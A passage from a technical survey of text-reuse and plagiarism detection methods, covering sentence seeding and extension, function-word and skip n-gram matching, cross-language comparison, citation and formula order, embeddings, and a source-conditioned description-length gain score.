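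The deep rewrite shares no trigrams with the original, but it keeps the town, the year, the month and the number forty. Comparing the sentences by their words, in any order, therefore gives it a score above zero. The independent sentence still scores higher.

A pair of sentences becomes a seed only if it also passes a threshold on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of distinct words they share divided by the sum of their distinct word counts. For the light rewrite this is 2 × 13/(19 + 15), or 0.76. This test presumably excludes pairs of short sentences whose cosine is high only because they share one rare word.

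Extension makes up for some of the weakness of single sentences. An independent writer may produce one sentence that resembles the original, but is less likely to produce five in a row. Suppose sentences 10, 11, 13 and 14 of the suspicious document match sentences 40, 41, 42 and 44 of the source, and sentence 16 matches sentence 90 by chance. If the program allows gaps of up to two sentences, it proceeds as follows:

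1. It groups the matched sentences of the suspicious document into one fragment, 10 to 16.
2. It groups the corresponding source sentences, which form two fragments, 40 to 44 and 90 alone.
3. It drops the fragment at 90 because it contains too few seeds.
4. It returns to the suspicious document with the remaining seeds and gets a tighter fragment, 10 to 14.
5. It adds up the weights of all the sentences in each fragment and computes the cosine of the two totals.

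If this cosine is high enough, the program reports sentences 10 to 14 as a reuse of 40 to 44. Otherwise it reduces the permitted gap by one sentence and repeats the procedure on the two fragments, which may split them into smaller, more similar pairs. It stops when the gap reaches a set minimum. The program can therefore start with a large gap, which bridges sentences that a rewriter changed too much to match, and shorten it only where the cosine is too low. It can also match fragments whose sentences are in a different order.

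Filtering deals with fragments that overlap. Sanchez-Perez and colleagues assume that someone may reuse a source passage several times, but that each sentence of the suspicious document comes from only one passage. When two candidate cases claim the same sentence, the program gives each a quality score:

quality = sim(O) + (1 − sim(O)) × sim(N)

O is the part of the suspicious fragment that both cases include, and N is the rest of the fragment. The similarity of each part is the average, over its sentences, of the highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the source fragment. If one case has similarities of 0.6 for O and 0.5 for N, its quality is 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.80. If the other has 0.7 and 0.1, its quality is only 0.73, although it matches O better. The program discards the case with lower quality entirely, then removes any case whose passages are too short.

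The assumption of a single origin suits ordinary plagiarism but works less well when a rewriter combines two passages of a source into one sentence, because the program can match only one of them.

Summaries need wider gaps than other disguises because they skip so much of the source. The program therefore runs the whole procedure with two gap settings. If the reused passages are much shorter than their sources, it reports the result from the summary setting.

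When Sanchez-Perez and colleagues tested the parts separately, the sentence weighting and the recursive extension each improved recall, and the overlap rule improved precision. The system found only 41% of the reused text in summaries, compared with 86% or more for exact copies, random edits and back-translation. A sentence that condenses a paragraph may share too few words with any single sentence of that paragraph to become a seed. The passages the system did report in summaries were almost always correct.

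### Matching the function words

Stamatatos introduced a method that compares sequences of function words. It can reveal copying after words are replaced with synonyms, and it can show exactly where a reused passage begins and ends.

Suchomel, Kasprzak and Brandejs (2012) built such a method into a working system, described in *Three way search engine queries with multi-feature document comparison for plagiarism detection*. Their program keeps only the 50 most frequent English words from each document and records every run of eight words in what is left. It drops any run in which every word is one of the six most common (the, of, and, a, in, to) or the possessive 's, since such runs turn up in unrelated texts. The remaining runs serve as seeds.

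The Marren sentence has eight function words, so it contains at most one such run, and only if "until" is on the list of 50. The method therefore works best on passages of several sentences.

Matching runs of eight function words fails when the grammar changes. Adding, removing or replacing one function word breaks up to eight runs, and changing one in every eight leaves no run intact, just as changing one word in every k defeats winnowing. In the Marren example, eight function words span about 20 words, so one grammatical change per sentence could be enough. Even a rewriter who isn't trying to hide anything adds two function words by turning "the storm sank the boats" into "the boats were sunk by the storm".

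Suchomel and colleagues combined these runs with word 5-grams, sorting the words in each 5-gram alphabetically, and required at least four matches in a neighbourhood before reporting a passage. On their practice collection, the combined system found 81% of the text that a program had edited lightly, 44% of the text that people had paraphrased and 23% of the text that a program had edited heavily. In each group, at least 94% of what it reported was correct. The two kinds of match together still missed most of the human paraphrase, and the figures don't show how much the function words contributed.

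### Sorting and skipping words

Sorting the words in each n-gram alphabetically lets a program match n-grams that differ only in word order. For example, "Marren harbour froze" and "harbour Marren froze" both become "froze, harbour, Marren".

*Text Alignment Module in CoReMo 2.1 Plagiarism Detector* (Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos, 2013) extends this approach in the system that won the 2013 competition. The program removes common and very short words, stems the rest and sorts the words within each trigram. It also forms trigrams that skip words. From four consecutive content words it makes one trigram without the second word and another without the third, and from five it takes the first, third and fifth. This gives about four times as many trigrams as using consecutive words alone.

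The content words of the Marren sentence begin "harbour, Marren, froze, eleven, weeks", and those of the light rewrite include "Marren, harbour, eleven, weeks". Skipping "froze" in the first and "harbour" in the second leaves "Marren, eleven, weeks" in both. The two sentences share only two content-word trigrams without sorting or skipping, but nine when both are used.

The gain is a larger number of matches. The original now has 40 trigrams and the light rewrite has 36, and they share nine. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 9/67, or 0.13, about the same as the 0.14 for ordinary trigrams. But extension needs enough seeds close together, and nine are easier to join than two.

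Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos found little sign that adding trigrams with skips causes many more accidental matches. In the English source documents of a 2011 test collection, about 92% of sorted trigrams occurred in only one document. After they added the trigrams with skips, the share was still 90%.

Sorting and skipping still find a match when a rewrite swaps in an isolated synonym, inserts or deletes a word, or changes active to passive. They fail when the surviving words are too far apart. The deep rewrite keeps "Marren", "1854", "forty" and "March", but no three of these are within five content words of each other in the original, so it still has no match. The system also found only 22% of the reused text in summaries.

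### Adding synonyms

A program can also look for synonyms directly. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2014), in *Expanded N-Grams for Semantic Text Alignment*, built a table of synonyms by translating English words into another language and back. If "harbour" always becomes "Hafen" in German, and "Hafen" becomes "port" 60% of the time, then "port" has a probability of 0.6 as a substitute for "harbour". The formula adds up these chances over every possible intermediate word x:

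p(a | b) = Σ p(a | x) · p(x | b)

They used the table in two ways. One program adds variants of each n-gram to a document's list by replacing words with synonyms. It multiplies the synonyms' probabilities and drops variants whose product falls below a threshold. Without the threshold the list would grow too large, since a trigram whose words each have ten synonyms has 11³, or 1,331, versions. The other program doesn't add variants. It scores every n-gram of one document against every n-gram of the other, using the best possible pairing of their words. It can therefore match synonyms that appear in a different order, but it was too slow to finish on one of the 2014 test collections.

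In their tests, too, no single n-gram length worked for every disguise. On the 2013 test documents, the slower program with two-word n-grams had an overall score of 0.46 out of 1 for summaries but only 0.32 for exact copies. With five-word n-grams, it scored 0.05 for summaries and 0.89 for exact copies. An examiner who doesn't know how a text was disguised would have to try several lengths.

Ceska and Fox (2009), in *The Influence of Text Pre-processing on Plagiarism Detection*, found almost no benefit from matching synonyms, even though this should catch word-for-word replacement, the most common change in human paraphrase. They had students produce 550 plagiarised texts from Czech news articles and compared the documents by their four-word n-grams. Replacing synonyms with a shared code left the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 95.7%. Sorting the words inside the n-grams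 changed it by about 0.1 points. Removing common words lowered it to 93.9%, which supports Sanchez-Perez and colleagues' decision to keep them.

This was an easy test, because the students had instructions to reword at most 10% of the sentences. Ceska and Fox also tried synonyms on stories from nine British newspapers, some of which had rewritten the same agency reports. On these stories, comparing single words worked better than comparing longer n-grams, and the best way of handling synonyms raised the score only from 87.07% to 87.10%, which was not a statistically significant difference. One likely reason for the small gain is that journalists add and cut text about as often as they swap words, as Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues found, and a table of synonyms cannot restore a phrase they have cut.

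## Matching translated and restructured text

Shared phrases and tables of English synonyms don't help when the two texts are in different languages. An examiner must either compare the texts across languages or look for something that translation doesn't change, such as the order in which a text cites its sources.

### Four ways to compare across languages

The simplest method relies on related languages spelling many words alike. Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection*, tested a version that keeps only the letters a to z and the digits, cuts the text into character trigrams, weights them by tf-idf and compares two texts by cosine similarity.

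If we count only trigrams inside words, the English Marren sentence has 45 different ones and the German version has 43. They share nine. Six of these come from the name "Marren" and the year "1854", so these two factual anchors account for most of the score. Of the other three, one comes from "froze" and "fror", one from "fishing" and "Fischerboote", and one, "rbo", is a coincidence between "harbour" and "Fischerboote".

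Explicit semantic analysis describes a text by its similarity to a fixed set of articles that exist in both languages. Suppose the set has three articles, on harbours, sea ice and railways. A program compares the English Marren sentence with the three English articles, word by word, and gets similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It compares the German sentence with the German articles and gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. These two lists can be compared across languages, and the cosine between them is 0.98. A German text about trains might get 0.1, 0 and 0.6, which would give a cosine of 0.28 with the English sentence.

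In practice the set is much larger. Potthast and colleagues used about 36,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. The two versions of an article only have to cover the same subject, so nobody needs to translate them. But the resulting numbers describe what a text is about, so a German historian who had never seen the Marren article could write a text with nearly the same numbers.

Dictionary scoring, which Potthast and colleagues call alignment-based similarity analysis, estimates whether one text is a translation of the other. A program first learns a dictionary from sentences paired with their translations. If "harbour" often appears in sentences whose German version contains "Hafen", that pair gets a high probability. To compare a text d with a possible translation d′, the program adds up the probabilities p(x, y) for every word x in d and every word y in d′:

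w(d | d′) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y)

The similarity measure subtracts 0.1 for each word x that has no possible translation in d′. Machine translation normally multiplies the words' scores, so a single word without a counterpart would reduce the total to zero. Adding the scores instead means that a few such words don't rule out a match for a long text.

The program then multiplies the sum by a factor for length, because translations between two given languages tend to grow or shrink by a typical amount:

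length factor = exp(−½ · ((|d′| / |d| − μ) / σ)²)

Here μ is the average ratio of the two lengths and σ is its standard deviation. For English and German, Potthast and colleagues found a μ of 1.089 and a σ of 0.268. A German candidate for a 1,000-character English text therefore has a factor of 1 if it is 1,089 characters long and 0.31 if it is 1,500 characters long.

An examiner can also translate everything into one language and then use ordinary text-reuse methods. Translating the German Marren sentence into English would produce something like the back-translation shown earlier, which restores some of the original's trigrams. In 2014 Gipp and colleagues judged this impractical for a collection the size of the web, since the examiner would have to translate every foreign document in it. This objection is weaker now that developers translate web pages in bulk for training. An owner can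 also translate one article into each language of the corpus, which requires less translation.

Matching text by translation works best when the detector uses the same translator that produced the text. Gipp and colleagues call the good early results on translated cases at PAN misleading because the entrants used services similar or identical to the one that had produced the test cases. An auditor might benefit in the same way if the developer used a popular translation model.

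### A test on 120,000 documents

Potthast and colleagues compared character trigrams, explicit semantic analysis and dictionary scoring on two collections. The first was European Union legal documents that professional translators had put into many languages, and the second was Wikipedia articles on the same subjects in different languages. From each collection they took 10,000 documents that existed in English, German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Polish, and always paired English with one of the other five.

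In the first experiment, each method received a document and ranked the 10,000 documents in the other language by similarity to it, ideally with the document's counterpart first. Dictionary scoring was almost perfect on the legal texts, except in Polish, and poor on Wikipedia in every language. The other two methods, character trigrams and explicit semantic analysis, had medium to good results on both collections, and trigrams did better in most cases.

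The second experiment measured how closely each method's rankings match those made within one language. For an English document and its German counterpart, for example, the researchers ranked the German documents by similarity to the English document using a cross-language method, and again by similarity to the German counterpart using plain word matching. They compared the top 100 places of the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same, about 0 when there is no relationship and −1 when one order reverses the other. The table gives averages over 1,000 documents.

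| English paired with | Wikipedia: dictionary scoring | Wikipedia: semantic analysis | Wikipedia: character trigrams | Legal texts: dictionary scoring | Legal texts: semantic analysis | Legal texts: character trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
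| Dutch | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Polish | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Dictionary scoring again did well on most of the legal texts and badly on Wikipedia, for two possible reasons that the experiment can't separate. Wikipedia articles on one subject are often written independently, so there may be no translation to detect. The dictionary also came from the same kind of legal text that the method did well on, and Potthast and colleagues suggest that a more varied source might have helped.

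For an auditor, the poor result on Wikipedia may even count in favour of dictionary scoring, because a method that matches independent articles about one subject would also flag people who never copied anything. Web pages that a developer translates with a model are much closer to the legal collection, where each sentence has a counterpart.

The experiments provide little evidence about false accusations, because every document had a counterpart. An auditor often has to decide whether a counterpart exists, which requires a cut-off score. Potthast and colleagues warn that the scores of different methods are on different scales and that only the ranking is meaningful, so a cut-off for one method is useless for another.

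### Searching without translating

In later systems, the weak point was finding the source documents. *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents* (Meuschke, Stange and colleagues, 2019) cites a system that found 82% of the translated reuse in a test collection when given the right pair of documents, and 93% of what it reported was correct. On the same collection, the best method for finding the source documents had a recall of only 75%. If the two steps miss cases independently, a complete system would find about 62% of the reuse.

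Multilingual embeddings have changed this first step most. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a multilingual model produces similar lists for a sentence and its translation. Developers usually achieve this by training one model to predict hidden words in text from many languages. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of cross-language search, reports that such embeddings now retrieve documents better than methods based on translation. A model that covers more languages tends to perform worse in each, so text translated into a rarely used language may still be harder to trace.

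*A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can also support languages with few resources. It finds candidate sources with multilingual thesauri, which group words of the same meaning across languages, then compares the texts in detail with multilingual versions of BERT, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it. The method uses no machine translation, and its results were the best published at the time for French, Russian and Armenian. Armenian is a useful test because it has its own alphabet, so Armenian and English texts would share almost no character trigrams.

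None of these methods can tell a translation from an independent text that makes the same points. *Deep Investigation of Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection Methods* (2017) states that "there is no way of knowing why texts are similar".

### Citations in the same order

A program can compare the citations in two documents without knowing either language. Gipp and Meuschke's *Citation Pattern Matching Algorithms for Citation-based Plagiarism Detection* describes three ways to do this, which differ in how much rearrangement they tolerate. Suppose a source document cites eight works in the order A B C D E F G H. A plagiarist moves the last three citations to the front, adds two citations to other works (each marked x) and swaps D and E, so the suspicious document cites F G H x A B C x E D.

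| Method | What it looks for | What it matches here |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common citation sequence | The longest series in the same order, skipping anything in between | A B C E, or 4 of 8 |
| Greedy citation tiling | Unbroken runs in the same order, wherever they appear | F G H and A B C, or 6 of 8 |
| Citation chunking | Clusters of shared citations, in any order | All 8 |

Greedy tiling finds the longest unbroken run that both documents share, marks it as used, and repeats the search on what remains until no shared run reaches a minimum length. In the example the minimum is two, so the swapped pair doesn't count.

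Chunking starts at a shared citation and moves forward. It adds the next shared citation if at most one unshared citation comes in between, or if there are no more unshared citations in between than shared citations already in the chunk. A long chunk can therefore bridge a wider gap, which helps when a plagiarist has added material from other sources. The program then compares chunks by counting the works they both cite.

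The longest common sequence method fails when a rewriter moves whole sections. Tiling handles moved sections but fails when a journal style turns "[3, 1, 2]" into "[1–3]", or when a rewriter cites one work several times where the source cited it once. Chunking handles both of these changes, but that tolerance also makes it the most likely to match two independently written surveys of one field, which may well cite the same works close together. Gipp and Meuschke suggest giving more weight to rare references. Two articles that share a work cited by only five others are more suspicious than two that share a work cited by 500.

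Gipp and colleagues' study of 185,000 biomedical articles also covered paraphrase. For the ten most suspicious paraphrased pairs, ranking by longest common sequence put the earlier article first in eight cases and never lower than fourth. Ranking by matching runs of 16 characters put it first in only four cases, and once as low as eighteenth.

Citation order also raised far fewer false alarms. The researchers had to go through 235 pairs from the text method to collect 30 usable ones, because the other 205 were editorials, updated medical guidelines and similar documents that reuse wording legitimately. With the longest common citation sequence, they had to go through 31.

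Shared references also speed up the search. The collection contains about 17 billion pairs of articles, and only about 39 million of them have a reference in common. Citation analysis took 14.7 hours when it required at least five shared references, while Gipp and colleagues estimate that comparing the text of every pair would take 140 years. This comparison overstates the advantage, because a text search can also avoid comparing every pair by using an index of fingerprints.

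The study found real cases of plagiarism. By the time of publication, journals had retracted three medical studies, and the earlier articles' authors had confirmed plagiarism in six more. The researchers also showed 13 people an excerpt from the doctoral thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former German defence minister, which contains translated plagiarism. Seven preferred to see only the matching citations, six wanted citations and text together, and nobody chose text alone.

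An auditor who can read a training corpus that includes scientific papers could use citation order to match rewritten papers to their originals. The paraphrasing system that Ertan and colleagues describe leaves citations unchanged, so a paper it rewrote would keep them in the original order even if every sentence changed. A developer who wanted to hide the source could delete the citations.

### Formulas and semantic roles

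Mathematics papers cite little, but their formulas also survive translation. Meuschke and colleagues adapted the citation methods to identifiers, the letters and symbols that stand for quantities in a formula. One measure compares how often each identifier occurs in two papers, another finds their longest common sequence of identifiers, and a third looks for blocks of at least five identifiers that appear in the same order in both.

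In one study, researchers placed ten papers that journals had retracted for plagiarism, along with their sources, in a collection of about 102,500 scientific papers. For each retracted paper, they retrieved 100 candidate sources by text, 100 by citations and 100 by identifiers. The text and citation searches each found the true source in nine cases, and the identifier search found it in seven. The searches missed different cases, so their combined results included all ten sources.

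In the detailed comparison, text matching ranked the true source first in nine cases and identifier tiles did so in seven. The tiles would also have reached nine if the search had supplied all the sources. The comparison probably makes text matching look better than it is, because reviewers notice copied wording more easily than copied ideas, so retracted papers contain a lot of copied wording. Citation sequences ranked the true source first in only five cases, mainly because the software missed many citations. After the researchers corrected the data by hand, four cases had scores about twice their threshold for suspicion.

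To set the cut-offs, they scored a million random pairs of papers, leaving out pairs with a common author or a citation between them. They went down each measure's list from the highest score and took the score of the first pair on unrelated subjects as the cut-off. One retracted paper scored below the cut-off on every measure, so an examiner relying on the cut-offs would have missed it, although identifier tiles ranked its source first.

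Meuschke and colleagues then searched the whole collection for unknown cases, again leaving out pairs with a common author. The ten highest-ranked pairs included two of the retracted papers and one new suspect. Five were legitimate reuse, with a citation the software had failed to recognise, and two were false alarms. In one of the false alarms, both papers listed combinations of the letters a, b and c.

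The newly suspected paper is the best evidence here that the order of an argument can reveal copying. It took the structure of its argument, the sequence of formulas, several cited works and many of the remarks from an earlier paper on black holes, and about 80% of the content overlapped. The earlier paper's author called it plagiarism, and the journal was still examining the case. But the program found the paper through its formulas, and people recognised the copied argument only when they read the two papers side by side.

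Semantic roles record who did what to whom, so they help compare sentences whose grammar has changed. For example, "the storm sank the boats" and "the boats were sunk by the storm" have the same roles. Meuschke and colleagues list systems that combine roles with word similarity, but give no score for them. They note that such analysis takes too much computing to run on a whole collection, so it can only check candidates found by a method that needs less.

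### Events, names and topics in ordinary prose

Novels and news reports seldom contain citations or formulas, but they do mention events, people and places in some order. Gipp and colleagues describe citation analysis as one case of a more general technique for finding patterns in any kind of marker. The three citation methods would run just as well on the names and dates in a history of Marren, and rare names could again count for more than common ones.

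Comparing the order of topics is difficult because independent texts can share an order by chance. If two writers each put the same four topics in a random order, their orders match one time in 24, and with eight topics one time in 40,320. Independent texts would match far more often than this, because many subjects have a natural order.

Researchers have tested a similar kind of matching on stories. In the competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a program reads a story and decides which of two others is more like it. Similarity depends on the theme, the course of action (the sequence of events) and the outcome, not on names or settings. In one example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. The better match is a story in which Alex loses a ring while swimming and Karen returns it, and the worse one is about Brian, who finds his own lost backpack.

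The test used plot summaries of four to eight sentences from Wikipedia. Random guessing would be right half the time. Choosing the story with more shared words was right 56% of the time. The best of three embedding models and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, were each right 67% of the time. These figures understate what programs can do, because the organisers kept only the cases on which two commercial language models had disagreed. Without that filter, language models generally solved the task very well.

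People found these cases hard too. The organisers estimate that a single annotator was right 78% of the time. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.33 for the choice between the two stories. When annotators marked whether the course of action had contributed to their decision, agreement was only 0.07. This may be partly because the instructions didn't say when to mark each aspect. Still, it is a reason not to ask a judge or jury to decide by impression whether two stories share a sequence of events.

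Stories in this competition resemble each other only loosely, while a rewritten story would resemble its source much more. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gives its annotators a similar definition, and its highest rating is for stories with the same themes, events and outcome, "just using a different wording". That description fits a laundered short story reasonably well, and programs would presumably recognise such pairs more often than the ones in the competition.

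A similar plot doesn't prove copying, and the competition didn't test for it. Hatzel and colleagues mention earlier collections that come closer to such a test, built from lists of film remakes and retellings, where one work is known to derive from another. To measure how well the order of events reveals reuse, researchers would also need independent works with similar plots, so that they could count how many are wrongly flagged as copies.

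*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) describes an entry that replaces names with pseudonyms before it aligns the sentences of two stories, so that a shared name doesn't count as evidence of a shared plot. A detector for copied stories would also have to treat names differently, because a shared unusual name is some of the best evidence of reuse. Pseudonyms would be useful mainly when the rewriter had already renamed the characters.

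## Matching by meaning and by predictability

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that help programs find translated text, also work within a single language. A program that compares embeddings can match the deep rewrite of the Marren sentence to its original, although the two share no trigrams, because both describe a harbour closed by ice. It may also match the independent sentence about the same winter, which describes the same event. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use a more specific measure: how much easier a suspicious document becomes for a language model to predict when the model has the source.

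### Comparing passages by embedding

Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, until the two texts of a pair get similar embeddings. A detector built on such a model works in five steps:

1. It splits both documents into passages, usually sentences or paragraphs.
2. It computes an embedding for each passage.
3. For each passage of the suspicious document, it finds the source passage with the highest cosine similarity.
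4. It keeps the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
5. It merges neighbouring pairs into longer passages.

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) used the first four steps as a baseline for that year's competition, with paragraphs as the passages. For each embedding model, they chose the threshold that best separated reused paragraphs from others in the training data. Guo and colleagues list thresholds of 0.727 for embeddings from Llama-3.3-70B, 0.697 for Linq-Embed-Mistral (a model built for search) and 0.596 for a version of Qwen2. A similarity of 0.65 would count as reuse with the Qwen2 model but not with the other two.

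*Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that compares sentences and includes the merging step. It accepts a pair of sentences if their similarity is above 0.35 with one embedding model, 0.50 with another, or 0.55 with tf-idf. If all three fall short, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences checks the five best candidates from each measure. Accepting a pair on any one measure catches more reuse but also lets in more chance matches.

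The program merges neighbouring matches much as Sanchez-Perez and colleagues' system does, but only if the matches come in the same order in both documents and are at most five sentences apart in each. Reversing the order of the sentences therefore defeats it. On a sample of the competition data, the program found 58% of the reused text, and 60% of what it reported was correct. Su and colleagues say that it handles verbatim copying well but has trouble with complex rewrites.

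Word matching can still do better than embeddings. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the document's length. It beat an embedding baseline at finding sources in the 2026 PAN competition. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to technical terms that survive heavy paraphrase.

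### Independent texts on one subject

Like explicit semantic analysis, embeddings give independent texts on the same subject high similarity scores. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured this with news articles in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They had three language models rewrite articles as another newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. A detector that counts shared five-word phrases linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the rewrites.

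Embeddings gave the rewrites high scores, with median cosine similarities to the original of 0.89 to 0.98. But independent reports of the same event scored nearly as high, with medians of 0.84 to 0.94. The best embedding model still ranked most rewrites above the independent reports, so the scores are useful, but they are so close together that a threshold is hard to choose. An auditor who chose one by comparing rewrites with unrelated articles would probably set it well below 0.84 and flag most of the independent reports as copies.

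Metales and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the share of names in the later report that do not appear in the earlier one. A reporter who covers an event independently usually talks to different people and so names new ones, while a rewrite mostly repeats the old names. This measure separated rewrites from independent reports with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about as good as the best embedding model. The test favoured this measure because the models were told to keep every name. It recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on a common source.

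Embeddings showed the same weakness on competition data. Greiner-Petter and colleagues had included paragraphs that a language model paraphrased without using the source, to catch programs that flag any machine-written text. Two of their embedding baselines flagged a larger share of these paragraphs than of the reused ones, twice as large with the Llama embeddings. They suspect this happened because they had paired papers on similar subjects. That would explain a high rate of false flags, but not why it was higher than the rate of true ones.

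A measure can also look convincing only because researchers tested it against the wrong texts. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had coding agents rewrite six open-source programs. The rewrites kept 48% of the originals' distinctive details, such as unusual strings and settings, which is 35 percentage points more than unrelated programs shared with the originals. The researchers then wrote their own programs for the same tasks without the originals at hand. The share of details kept distinguished the rewrites from these programs with an AUC of only 0.40, which is no better than guessing. With only one independent program for each task, the estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of what the rewrites kept came from the task rather than the original. An auditor of text likewise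 needs comparison documents on the same subject by people who never saw the source.

### Predicting a text with and without its source

Guo and colleagues use a frozen language model, meaning its weights stay fixed throughout the test. The model scores the suspicious document P twice, once alone and once with the candidate source S placed before it. If P draws on S, P should be easier to predict when S comes first.

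Their name for the score, source-conditioned description-length gain, comes from information theory. A text to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a well-predicted text has a short description. With natural logarithms, the two description lengths for a document with tokens x₁ … xₙ are:

L₀(P) = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

L_S(P) = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | S, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The first is the negative log-likelihood of P, and the second is the same quantity with S in front. The gain is the difference between them:

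D(P ← S) = L₀(P) − L_S(P) = ln p(P | S) − ln p(P)

Both lengths are sums over the same tokens, so the gain splits exactly into one number for each token:

gᵢ = ln p(xᵢ | S, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A token's gain is positive if the source makes the token more probable, zero if the source makes no difference, and negative if the source makes it less probable.

The deep rewrite of the Marren sentence ends with "forty crews waited for the March thaw". The table treats each of these words as one token and gives its invented probability when the model has the original sentence and when it has an independent account of the same winter. The independent account mentions the crews and the March thaw but not the number forty.

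| Word | No source | With the original | Gain | With the independent account | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forty | 0.002 | 0.30 | 5.01 | 0.002 | 0 |
| crews | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| waited | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| for | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0 |
| March | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| thaw | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
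| Total | | | 11.08 | | 5.30 |

The log-likelihood of the seven words is −21.93 without a source and −10.85 with the original. The difference, 11.08, is the sum of the gains. The original therefore makes these words about 65,000 times as probable and shortens their description by 16 bits. The independent account gives a smaller total gain of 5.30. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from "forty", the factual anchor that only the original contains.

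The total gain grows with length, so Guo and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens. In the example, the average gain is 1.58 with the original and 0.76 with the independent account. An average over a whole document can hide a short reused passage. If 300 of 10,000 tokens have a gain of 1.5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.045. Guo and colleagues therefore also try averaging only the largest gains, for example the top 2%, which here gives 1.5.

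The score is called directional because exchanging P and S generally gives a different result. However, an examiner cannot tell from the score who copied from whom. If the suspicious document were the older text and the candidate source the copy, the copy would still help a model predict the older text. In a perfectly consistent model, the total gain would be the same in both directions, since it equals ln [p(P, S) / (p(P) · p(S))] either way. Only dates or other outside evidence can show which text came first.

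### Removing the source piece by piece

If reused content causes the gain, removing that content from the source should reduce the gain. Guo and colleagues tested this on 300 pairs of documents from the PAN 2025 data, in which language models had paraphrased passages from one scientific paper and put them into another. For each pair, they cut one source passage into eight pieces and gave a frozen model all eight, six, four, two or none of them. They replaced each missing piece with a passage of about the same length from a news article. They repeated the test with five random selections for each pair and with three frozen models of about eight billion parameters, made by Qwen, Meta and Mistral.

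The average gain on reused text rose steadily with the share of the passage the model had. In a straight-line fit, restoring the whole passage raised the gain by 0.16 to 0.17 per token, depending on the model, making a typical token about 18% more probable. On newly written text, the increase was only 0.01 to 0.02. The effect on the restored passage was probably larger than 0.17, because the average also includes other reused passages whose sources the model did not have.

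This is good evidence that the gain depends on the source's content and not just on the presence of extra text. It is weaker evidence that the gain depends on reuse, because replacing part of a scientific paper with news removes the subject as well as the reused content. A stricter test would use replacement passages from independent papers on the same subject. The increase on newly written text is small even though the two papers in a pair usually have similar subjects, which somewhat reduces this concern.

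### Scientific papers

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the score could distinguish pairs of papers with reuse from pairs without it. Their collection, also from the PAN 2025 data, has 4,777 pairs with reuse and 2,014 without. They split it into training and test pairs in 20 ways, with no document in both sets, and report the median result. The table gives their figures for the plain average gain, using the Llama model, and for three simpler methods.

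| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| N-gram overlap | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings (Linq) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| BM25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

F1 scores understate the differences between the methods. About 70% of the pairs contain reuse, so a program that flagged every pair would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.83. BM25's F1 is barely higher. Guo and colleagues also tested a chat version of Llama, which labelled nearly all the pairs as plagiarism and had the same F1 of 0.83.

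The methods differ more in their false positive rates. The gain's rate is half that of n-gram overlap, but it still flags one independent pair in five. If one pair in a hundred contained reuse, fewer than 5% of the flagged pairs would be true cases. The rate is high partly because the researchers chose the threshold to maximise F1, which favours a lenient threshold when most pairs are positive. The AUC of 0.94 suggests that a stricter threshold would remove many false alarms, but they don't report how many true cases the method would still catch at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

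Their comparison probably understates what embeddings can do. The competition baseline compares paragraphs, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of long chunks into one embedding for each document, which dilutes a reused passage. They then applied a threshold of 0.697 that the organisers had tuned on paragraphs. The embeddings' AUC of 0.79 doesn't depend on the threshold and is still much lower than the gain's, but the averaging affects it too.

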